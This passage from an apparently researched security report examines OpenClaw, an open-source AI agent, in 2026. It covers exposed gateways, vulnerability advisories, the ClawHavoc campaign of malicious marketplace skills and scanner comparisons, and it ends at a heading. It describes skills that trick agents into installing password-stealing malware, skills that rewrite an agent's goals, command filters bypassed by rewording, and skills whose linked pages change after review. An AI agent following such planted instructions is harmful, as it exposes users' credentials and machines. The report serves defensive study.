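The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* credits researchers at the security company DepthFirst with finding the flaw. The project fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 at the end of January, before MITRE's public record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February.

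Many owners did not update promptly. Heal Security, republishing SecurityScorecard's findings, reports that 78% of exposed copies still ran versions with the old Clawdbot or Moltbot names after the fix was released. SecurityScorecard also flagged 12,812 exposed copies as vulnerable to remote code execution. SiliconANGLE says this is 63% of observed deployments, but 12,812 is only 45% of the 28,663 addresses in the same article, so the percentage must be calculated from a different total.

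To exploit CVE-2026-25253, an attacker had to get the owner to open a malicious link, so an old version on a public address was also not necessarily open to immediate takeover. The same attack could work against a gateway that was completely private.

### 21,000, 63,000 or 135,000 copies

Censys counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January by searching for web pages with either of the program's two older names in their titles. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, used the same kind of search three days later and found 17,470. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz at Bitsight, reported more than 30,000 over almost two weeks.

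The figure of 135,000 comes from SecurityScorecard, which published its report on 9 February with a live dashboard. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an independent commentary, notes that the dashboard updated every 15 minutes. This partly explains why press figures differed. SiliconANGLE cited 28,663 network addresses from the research, while the headlines in Techzine (*Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*) and The Register (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*) gave higher numbers. One address can host several copies, so there can be more copies than addresses, but a ratio of almost five to one seems high for that alone to explain.

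The figure of 63,070 is a later count from the security blog CyberDesserts (2026), published in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. On 31 March, the blog searched Censys's data for machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* gives a much larger number for February, but it counted every machine with OpenClaw's usual port open, which other programs can also use.

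| Date in 2026 | What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Control pages with an older name in the title | 21,639 | Censys |
| 3 February | Control pages, also by title | 17,470 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| 27 January to 8 February | Copies seen during the period | Over 30,000 | Cruz |
| 9 February | Network addresses with a control panel | 28,663 | SiliconANGLE |
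| February | Copies on SecurityScorecard's dashboard | Over 135,000 | The Register |
| 18 February | Machines with the usual port open | Over 312,000 | Flare |
| 31 March | Machines that Censys identified as OpenClaw | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53%, from 135,000 to 63,070. It argues that the two numbers are comparable because both companies identify the software by its responses, but the companies use different scanners with different rules. Comparing the 63,070 with Censys's own January figure would instead show exposure almost tripling. That comparison is no better, because the January search looked only for the software's old names.

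Counts based on the same company's data can also differ widely. Claw Times reports that Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview at the RSAC 2026 conference and got a count of almost 500,000, about eight times CyberDesserts' result. The counts support the claim that tens of thousands of copies were reachable in early 2026, but they don't show whether exposure was rising or falling by March.

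### Exposed and compromised copies

Most of the copies that Censys found in January still required a token, so a stranger could load the page but not use the agent. But Zheng and colleagues cite a March investigation by the security journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of control interfaces that exposed complete configuration files, including API keys and login tokens, to anyone.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE reasonably takes this as a sign that some of the affected systems had already been compromised, but the link does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, because the breaches may have come first. In SecurityScorecard's *What Are the Real Security Risks of Agentic AI and OpenClaw*, Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it was "only a matter of time" before attackers exploited the exposed copies.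 His wording suggests that the company had not yet seen them do so.

Some later reports do describe misuse. DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* attributes large-scale collection of prices and product listings to OpenClaw agents, along with some attempts to take over customer accounts. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, considers these agents compromised. The takeover attempts are hard to explain innocently, but an agent collecting prices on its owner's instructions would send much the same traffic to a shop's website as a compromised one.

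The best-supported case of compromise occurred in early 2026, when an attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, and released a malicious version that reached systems running OpenClaw. Zheng and colleagues report that a security firm found signs of the malicious code running on affected machines. Closing the gateway to the internet would not have prevented this, because the code arrived through the library.

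### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues collected the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of the program where each flaw occurred.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Links to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
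| Calls to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Installing plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text given to the model | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most advisories and also the most serious ones, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high.

Many of the flaws in OpenClaw's links to chat apps arose because the code for each of the 15 messaging platforms it supported checked separately whether a sender was allowed to give the agent orders. Several of these checks identified people by details that users can change, such as a display name, so a stranger could pass as an approved person by taking that person's name.

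The rules for approving commands also had one underlying weakness. OpenClaw checked a command's text to determine whether it was safe, but the same command can be written in many ways. Researchers kept finding forms that the rules did not recognise, and each became a separate advisory.

Only 11 advisories concern the text given to the model, where prompt injection happens. This count can understate the problem, because an advisory normally describes a coding mistake that a developer can correct, whereas prompt injection "is not solved", according to the January documentation. The project also publishes a list of common findings that it closes without action, so the count leaves out some risks.

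### Poor code or close scrutiny

The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw was the most talked-about agent program, its code was public, and the first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit. The pace then rose from about four a day to more than twelve in the second half of February, and fell to about five a day in March and April. The code would not have become three times worse in two weeks, so the February peak must mostly reflect more people looking.

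Attention also affects which parts of a program look weak. In an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, the rules for approving commands were the largest group, with 24.2%. By April they had dropped to third place, although their number had grown, because researchers had moved on to the gateway and the chat apps. (The paper's February figures are not entirely consistent. It attributes 73 advisories to the initial audit in one place and 190 in another.)

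But the pattern of these flaws reflects badly on the design. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw enforced trust separately in each layer, and often at each place in the code that needed a check, instead of at a few shared boundaries. Each separate version of a check can contain its own mistake, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. Flaws that seemed moderate on their own could also be combined. The researchers describe three, in the gateway and the program that runs commands, that together let an attacker without a login take control of the computer.

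Commercial agents have some of the same weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. Both products had gone through stricter development and review than most community software, but the testers were able to run their own code on the machines running each agent. One product approved commands by matching their text against lists, much as OpenClaw did, and the testers bypassed this check with methods similar to those that worked on OpenClaw.

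Two products are too few to show that commercial agents are as flawed as OpenClaw, and the testers had advantages that outsiders would lack, such as access to the source code of at least one product. Still, the tests are evidence against blaming OpenClaw's problems only on volunteers or AI-written code. Filtering commands by their text is a tempting shortcut for anyone who builds an agent.

OpenClaw probably has so many advisories largely because it has been scrutinized so closely, and its design probably explains why so many of them are similar. A fair comparison with other programs would require the number of flaws per line of code after a similar amount of review, which these studies do not provide.

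### ClawAudit

Zhang and colleagues used the advisories to find out whether automatic tools could have caught the flaws earlier. Their system, ClawAudit, adds rules for agent programs to two existing code scanners. It has 47 rules for Semgrep, which looks for suspicious patterns in code, and 30 for CodeQL, which can also follow data from one part of a program to another.

To test the rules fairly, the researchers wrote them from the earlier 229 of their 446 advisories and collected the other 217 only after the rules were final.

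| Scanner | Share of the 217 detected with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

With CodeQL, the number of detected advisories rose from about 30 to about 163. The rules did almost as well on new advisories as on the ones they were derived from, within four percentage points, so they were not just matching old bugs. The standard rules missed most of the flaws because they cover mistakes common in ordinary software and don't specify, for example, which function in an agent program decides whether a tool may run.

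However, all 217 test cases come from OpenClaw. If its developers repeat their mistakes, as Suwansathit and colleagues found, rules based on the first half of the advisories should do well on the second half. The same rules might do worse on an agent program written by other developers.

A high detection rate is also weak evidence that a scanner is useful in daily work, because a scanner that flagged every line would detect every flaw. When Zhang and colleagues tried ClawAudit on live code, many of its warnings were false alarms, and people had to do a lot of checking. They suggest adding a filter that considers what the code means before anyone uses the rules in production. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a large project with a security team, but a single maintainer would more likely switch the scanner off.

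### What the project changed

Much of the repair work in the spring concerned the shared token, which protects a gateway only while it stays secret. Besides the theft through malicious links, OpenClaw also leaked the token in more ordinary ways. According to an advisory on GitLab, its macOS app put the token into a web address when it opened the control page, and the browser then stored it. Version 2026.3.7 fixed this. GitLab's *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the codes that owners use to connect new devices. Each code contained the permanent token or password, so anyone who found an old code in a chat or screenshot could recover it. Version 2026.3.12 fixed that flaw, and a test release in May also required approval for devices that connect with such a code.

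OpenClaw also began to block risky actions that it had previously only warned about. Since a test release at the end of March, it has blocked plugin installations if its built-in scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish, unless the owner overrides the block. The same rule applies when the gateway installs software that a skill needs.

By October 2026 the gateway required a login by default, even from the same computer. It would not start on a network address that other computers could reach unless a login was set up, and it rejected blank passwords and placeholder tokens published in examples. It also refused connections through a proxy the owner had not configured. Owners can still choose to recognise chat users by changeable names, using options whose names begin with "dangerously".

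| Setting | January 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network address, ordinary installation | Same machine only | Same machine only |
| Network address, container | Unclear | All interfaces |
| Login to the gateway | Only if the owner set one | Required |
| Sandbox for tools | Optional | Optional, and off by default as of June |
| Stored credentials | Plain-text files | Plain text still allowed, with a safer option |

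Since February, OpenClaw has offered a safer way to handle credentials. An owner can replace a key in the settings with a reference to where the key is stored, but OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026) notes that "plaintext still works". Session transcripts also remain on disk, where any program that can read the owner's files can read them. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* says that OpenClaw now always removes recognised secrets from its logs and transcripts, but warns that transcripts can still include pasted secrets and file contents.

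The project now describes its defaults as conservative. OpenClaw's *Security*, the overview page from October, says, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". This is fair as a claim about keeping strangers out of an ordinary installation. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives in an email or web page that the owner asked the agent to read. The documentation in the June release still listed sandboxing as "off by default", so an agent that follows instructions in such a text runs its commands directly on the owner's computer.

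## Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026, as OpenClaw was becoming popular, attackers began filling its marketplace, ClawHub, with skills that led people to install password-stealing software. This let them reach users without exploiting any flaw in OpenClaw itself.

ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. Researchers found no sign that anyone checked skills before they appeared.

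### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 such skills by 29 January, mostly posing as tools for cryptocurrency traders. A much larger wave began on 31 January. One account published more than 350 skills within days, many of them duplicates under slightly different names, including 28 versions of one automatic updater.

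Two teams independently discovered the campaign and published on 1 February. One was OpenSourceMalware, whose researcher was Paul McCarty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. It found its first case within minutes because many of the harmful instructions were in plain view in a skill's opening paragraph.

The other team was at the security company Koi, where researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and validated every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. A day later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills.

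The 335 skills all used nearly the same trick. Each had professional-looking instructions for a useful tool, but claimed that the tool needed a helper program from another website. The helper was malware. Koi and Antiy CERT identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. (OpenSourceMalware thought it was a new strain of a different program, NovaStealer.)

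Of the other six skills, three asked users to install a fake login tool. Two had a backdoor hidden inside a working search tool for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The last, disguised as a weather assistant, sent OpenClaw's file of access keys to an outside address.

Koi sorted the campaign's skills by what they pretended to do:

| Apparent purpose | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and trading | 111 |
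| YouTube summaries and downloads | 57 |
| Finance and social media trends | 51 |
| Polymarket trading | 34 |
| Misspellings and variants of ClawHub's own tool | 29 |
| Automatic updates | 28 |
| Google Workspace | 17 |
| Ethereum transaction fees | 15 |
| Finding "lost" Bitcoin | 3 |

These add up to 345, ten more than the 335 in the campaign, so Koi must have miscounted or listed some skills twice. Nearly half involve cryptocurrency or Polymarket, whose users are likely to have money that a thief can move quickly. The YouTube tools and updaters could appeal to anyone.

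Antiy CERT argues that technical experience protected users less than one might expect. Many OpenClaw users were engineers, who tend to distrust unexpected email attachments but are less wary in a developer marketplace, where tools often do need extra components. This explanation is plausible, but Antiy CERT has no data on who installed the skills.

### 341, 824 and 1,184 malicious skills

| Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the number counts | Skills on ClawHub | Source |
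|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 | Results of an audit of every skill then listed | 2,857 | Koi |
| By 3 February | 386 | Skills from seven accounts | Not given | OpenSourceMalware |
| 5 February | 1,184 | All malicious packages found in the upload history | 3,498, after removals | Antiy CERT |
| 16 February | 824 | Koi's updated total | Over 10,700 | Koi |

The three best-known totals for malicious skills on ClawHub are 341, 824 and 1,184. The largest predates the total of 824 by eleven days, so the figures don't show steady growth. Antiy CERT, which reported the largest, searched ClawHub's whole upload history, including skills the marketplace had already removed, while Koi started from the skills listed at the time of its audit.

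Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT identified. One of them, the account behind the January wave, uploaded 677, almost twice as many as OpenSourceMalware had found. Part of the difference could come from counting new versions of the same skill as separate packages, but Antiy CERT does not say whether it did this.

Of the 1,184 malicious skills, Antiy CERT found 60 still accessible. Adding the other 1,124 to the 3,498 skills then on ClawHub gives at least 4,622 uploads, so probably no more than about a quarter of all skills uploaded by then were malicious. Dividing 1,184 by 3,498 would give 34%, which is misleading because most of the 1,184 were no longer among the 3,498.

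The 824 malicious skills Koi found equal 7.7% of the 10,700 skills on ClawHub in mid-February. That count seems to include the original 341, many of which were gone by then, so the malicious share of the skills still available was probably lower. The newer finds included fake security scanners.

OpenSourceMalware's figure of 386 slightly overstates the number of malicious skills. It includes both skills from one account, although the team's own list marks one of them, a Tesla tool, as not malicious.

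Other companies' early estimates also vary. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed, according to Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk, another security company, confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills. Many skills can deliver the same payload, so Snyk's 76 may not be comparable with Koi's 341.

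### An old fraud in a new setting

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to test detection tools. Of these, 607 (86.3%) relied on a false prerequisite, a harmful program that the skill told the user or the agent to install first.

This percentage describes the attacks that researchers already knew about. The team started from public reports of malicious skills, then searched for similar skills and for others from the same accounts. As a result, two accounts supplied 569 of the 703 skills. An attacker who published one carefully disguised skill would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

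The fraud is an old one. Guo and colleagues compare one of the skills with a phishing email that tells employees to install an urgent security update. Antiy CERT describes the campaign as a form of ClickFix, a trick that spread widely from 2024. In ClickFix, a page persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, supposedly to fix a problem. Misspelled names are also a familiar way to deceive people looking for a popular package.

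An agent may follow the instructions in a malicious skill, so the skill can act in the middle of a task the user requested, whereas a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it. Guo and colleagues point out that stealing a password can then look like setting up a login, and running an unknown program can look like preparing a tool.

It is unclear how often agents, rather than people, installed the malware. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that treats the false prerequisite as ordinary guidance and follows it, while Antiy CERT describes a person who downloads the file or copies the command, but neither measured how often each happened. This affects which defences would help, because a warning to users does little if the agent installs the program without asking them.

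Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals or instructions. One tried to rewrite the agent's purpose so that the agent would spread the attacker's project to other agents. Another instructed the agent to give a single fixed reply and explain nothing. These attacks have no close equivalent in ordinary malicious packages. They may be more common than 1.7% suggests, since a quiet change in an agent's priorities is harder to notice and report than malware on a computer.

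### Why 12%, 0.16% and 26% do not conflict

Two academic studies covered many more skills than Koi did, but from other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both teams collected the skills before or around the start of ClawHavoc.

| Study | When | What it counted | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 2026 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | January 2026 | Skills confirmed as malicious by running them | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
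| Liu and colleagues | December 2025 | Skills with at least one risky pattern | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% |

The 26.1% figure includes careless and merely risky skills, and it is also approximate. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between 23% and 30%, allowing for errors in their detector.

They also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The later study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, shares several authors and used the same two marketplaces, but confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious, about one-thirtieth of the earlier rate. The collections are not identical, but a gap this large suggests that suspicious-looking code is weak evidence of malicious intent. Penetration-testing tools and password managers, for example, have legitimate reasons to handle sensitive data.

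The later team ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address, and two researchers reviewed those by hand. They confirmed that 3.7% of the skills tested were malicious.

The tests missed some attacks, partly because each run lasted no more than a minute. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. If that holds for the rest, there were about 78 more malicious skills, which would raise the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained code that would run only when triggered, and it is unclear how much of that code would have done harm.

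Even if all 4,287 suspicious skills were malicious, the rate would be 4.4%, still well below Koi's 12%. For undetected attacks to explain the rest of the gap, the first filter must have missed thousands of malicious skills, and nobody has shown that it did.

A better explanation is that one campaign dominated a small marketplace. Without ClawHavoc's 335 skills, Koi's count falls to 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%. One attacker also dominated the academic study's count, with 85 skills that imitated well-known brands. Without those, the study's rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. The remaining rates still differ, but six skills are too few to say much about the rest of ClawHub.

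ClawHub accepted uploads directly, so one account could add hundreds of skills in a few days, while Skills.rest and skillsmp.com mainly index skills they find on GitHub. Indexing from GitHub did not keep malicious skills out, but the same 335 skills would have made up only 0.3% of the 98,380 skills.

A particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how they choose skills, so none of these rates measures it. A skill picked at random from ClawHub on 1 February had about a 12% chance of being malicious, but people search for skills that do a particular task, look at popular ones or follow a recommendation. A cryptocurrency trader therefore probably faced a higher risk than someone looking for a recipe tool.

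### Downloads, victims and losses

The original reports on ClawHavoc describe what the malware could steal but don't show what it actually stole. None gives the number of victims or the amount of money stolen.

Download counts are the best available figures. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for the largest account. Antiy CERT counted 14,285 for another account's 60 packages that it found still accessible. That is about 240 downloads per package, compared with about 20 for the largest account. One possible reason is that the second account copied the names of popular skills. Pluto Security's *Clawing Out* lists several of the copied names, including those of a coding agent and a PDF tool.

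Downloading one of these skills infected a computer only if the user or agent also installed the helper program, and some will have ignored that instruction or failed to complete it. The download counts may also include researchers and automated systems, and attackers have a reason to download their own skills repeatedly to make them look popular. The number of infected computers was therefore probably well below the number of downloads, but is unlikely to have been zero.

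A timeline in the appendix of Antiy CERT's report puts thousands of downloads and infected Windows and Mac users before 30 January. The timeline is poor evidence of infections because Antiy CERT labels it as AI-generated, and the report's main text dates the mass upload to 31 January. Only a few dozen of the malicious skills existed before that date.

Two cases that researchers cite as real-world misuse of skills are also weak evidence of harm to people who installed them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* lists a skill that delivered ransomware, but Liu and colleagues explain that this was a demonstration by the research group Cato CTRL. In the other case, an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, Liu and colleagues say the attackers used malicious MCP servers with Claude Code to automate their own break-ins, which is different from tricking users into installing a harmful skill.

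Losses may be hard to trace even if they were large. Someone whose cryptocurrency disappears may not connect the theft with a video tool installed weeks earlier, and the malware also takes passwords that criminals can use later. The lack of a published total is therefore weak evidence of how much users lost.

### How long removal took

Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills when it published its findings. OpenSourceMalware had contacted Steinberger and the marketplace's administrators several times by email and social media before getting a reply. It concluded from Steinberger's answer that the team did not intend to remove the skills.

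That conclusion proved wrong, at least for the marketplace. According to Antiy CERT, a GitHub notice on 3 February announced that people had removed the skills by hand. The notice came a week after the first malicious skill appeared and three days after the mass upload began. Nobody seems to have published removal times for individual skills.

At about the same time, OpenSourceMalware reported that the vast majority of the skills were still available in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository of skills. It also listed the largest account as already deleted from ClawHub. The two reports are compatible because a skill could disappear from the marketplace and remain in the repository.

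Sources also disagree about two accounts that joined the campaign slightly later. Pluto Security, writing a day after the first reports, says Steinberger quickly removed their skills. But on 5 February, Antiy CERT could still reach all 60 packages it attributed to one of the accounts. Antiy CERT also says ClawHub had made some malicious skills unsearchable, so the marketplace may have hidden these skills without disabling their download addresses. Or the attacker could have uploaded them again.

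Deleting a skill from ClawHub did not remove every copy. Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from GitHub's record of past changes. An undated page on skills.sh, another marketplace, lists a skill with the same false prerequisite, along with a security warning.

In a later review, Unit 42 found that ClawHub had either removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Ten of the 157 reported skills were still available on skills.rest and skillsmp.com when the researchers submitted their paper.

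### New rules for publishing

Steinberger's first change was to let users report skills. According to Antiy CERT, any logged-in user can have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hides a skill after three different users report it.

The rule for hiding skills through user reports works reasonably well against a single bad skill, but poorly against many. Hiding all 677 packages from the largest account this way would take 2,031 reports, from at least 102 people each using their full allowance. An administrator could achieve more by suspending the account. The rule also works only after someone has noticed the problem, and three people acting together could use it to hide a harmless skill.

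Antiy CERT considers the reporting system necessary but far from sufficient, and recommends automated analysis supported by a dedicated response team. Antiy and Koi both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in such recommendations. Still, the campaign supports their main point, because some of the harmful instructions were in a skill's first paragraph, where even a brief review before publication could have caught them.

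In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) reported on 9 February that ClawHub would automatically approve skills the scan found safe and show a warning on suspicious ones. According to Unit 42, ClawHub announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would also help with screening.

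## Marketplace checks and tools that change after review

ClawHub had no visible review when the ClawHavoc campaign filled it with malicious skills, but later added one through an agreement with VirusTotal. Before publishing a skill, a marketplace can check who the publisher is and how old the account is, compare the files with known malware, and search the code for risky patterns. It can also ask a language model whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose, and run the skill in a sandbox to watch what it does. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider sandboxing the most accurate test but an expensive one for a whole marketplace.

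A pass on any of these checks applies only to the version checked, and only as long as that version does not rely on outside material that can change. The developer can publish a different version a week later. A skill may also tell the agent to read a web page, which the page's owner can rewrite without changing the skill. Remote MCP servers are even harder to review because their operators can change the code without users installing anything.

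### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which together run ClawHub's screening. They compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026.

VirusTotal scans a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. It recognises known malware but cannot determine whether a skill requests more access than it needs. The static analysis tool searches the text and code for patterns such as embedded passwords or unsafe ways of running commands, but does not assess whether the skill's purpose justifies them. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which partly relies on a language model, reads a skill's instructions and declared abilities and warns about excessive authority or behaviour that the description leaves out. Koc and colleagues stress that SkillSpector's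 warnings are not accusations.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by this scanner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 26,527 |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of the three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

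The 10.4% overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector makes their disagreement look larger than it is, because SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so their results are clearly related. Koc and colleagues also report an agreement score that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This pair scores 0.082, but with such different flagging rates it could not have scored above about 0.14.

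VirusTotal and static analysis flag similar numbers of skills, so they are better evidence of disagreement. Their flags overlapped on only 586 skills, or 6.5% of those that either one flagged. A marketplace that used only one would miss most of what the other flags.

ClawHub uses a language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to reach a verdict on each skill based on the three scanners' results and information about the skill's origin and moderation history. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group.

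| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute the misses to malware usually sitting in bundled programs, which SkillSpector does not fully examine. This explains the misses, but not why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills much less often than clean ones. Part of the reason may be that SkillSpector returned no result for 1,231 skills, which the study counts as "not flagged" and which could include many of the malicious ones.

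The verdicts are automated, and the published data contains no human judgments to compare them with. They draw on the same three scanners, so a scanner's agreement with the verdict is not independent evidence that the scanner is accurate. The study measures how often the scanners differ but can't establish which of them is right. In the audits of MCP servers, people did check the results and found that many flags were wrong.

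### What one badge means

A clean VirusTotal badge means only that the antivirus engines did not recognise anything harmful in the files. VirusTotal raised no alarm on 87% of the skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious, mostly because the concerns were about authority and disclosure, which antivirus engines do not check. Even clean results from all three scanners do not show that a skill is safe. None of them raised an alarm on 50 of the 206 malicious skills, and ClawHub relied on its other information for those.

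Warnings are also hard to interpret. ClawHub's "suspicious" label covers 38% of the marketplace and means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without making this clear or properly checking who sends them. Another skill, which copies meeting notes to the user's computer, has a SkillSpector risk score of 100 but received a clean verdict because it openly describes the sensitive access it needs.

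Both decisions are reasonable, but a one-word badge cannot show the reasons for them. People who see a warning on more than a third of skills will probably learn to ignore it. A more useful badge would show which version the scanners examined, when they examined it, and what each one checked for. ClawHub's process already produces a "skill card" that could hold this information. The planned last step, a digital signature on the reviewed skill, was still a proposal at the time of the study.

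### postmark-mcp, an update that copied emails

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automatic emails such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through Postmark, had become harmful. An independent developer, not the company behind Postmark, had published it under a name that looked official.

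According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of each email to an address linked to the developer. Users had little chance of noticing because their messages still arrived as usual.

A reviewer who checked any earlier version would have correctly found nothing wrong. The clean history helped the developer, because people had already connected the server to real email accounts and stopped watching it closely. Users with automatic updates received the harmful version without choosing to install it.

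Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week, though npm download figures don't measure the number of users. The developer later removed the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but people who already had the package still needed to uninstall it and replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

### AIR's harmless skill

A skill's effect can also change while its files stay the same. In June 2026 the security company AIR showed this with brand-landingpage, a skill it presented as a way to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository that serves as a skill marketplace and has 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it within days, and it then appeared to share the repository's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, according to The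 Hacker News (2026).

The skill had no harmful code, but it referred the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled for setup instructions. At first, the page led to Google's real documentation. The scanners that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones used by skills.sh, examined only the submitted files and rated the skill safe. After people installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a small program, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

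*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), an article by a software trainer, reports an independent check of the traces that the experiment left on GitHub: the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill itself. The check confirms how the skill entered the marketplace. Hoppe also points out that a legitimate skill for a new product could contain almost the same instructions. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps its documentation to notice.

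These traces cannot confirm how many people the skill reached. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody outside AIR has verified this. AIR counted the email addresses that came back. This is better evidence than downloads because an agent had to run the program to send each address. But one person could use the skill on two computers, and AIR had a commercial reason to publish a high number because it was about to launch its own marketplace.

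AIR's description has also become stronger over time. In June, AIR said it had "reached" the agents, but its September article, *Plugin4Shell*, said it had "seized control" of them. The program only collected an email address. An attacker could have used the same access to do far more, depending on what each agent was allowed to do, but AIR did not demonstrate that on 26,000 machines.

The people who installed the skill had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to give AIR their addresses. AIR could have tested the scanners without an advertising campaign. It used the campaign to test whether ordinary users would install the skill, but the public evidence does not show that learning this justified collecting the data.

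Hoppe found the skill still available in the repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its results. People could still install it, but its effect depended on what AIR's page contained at the time, so Hoppe's subtitle, "An Attack That Is Still Live", is only partly right.

The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation already warned about skills that fetch outside pages, since the content can change after someone has reviewed the skill. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes, since a scanner only checks the fixed version it is given.

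### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

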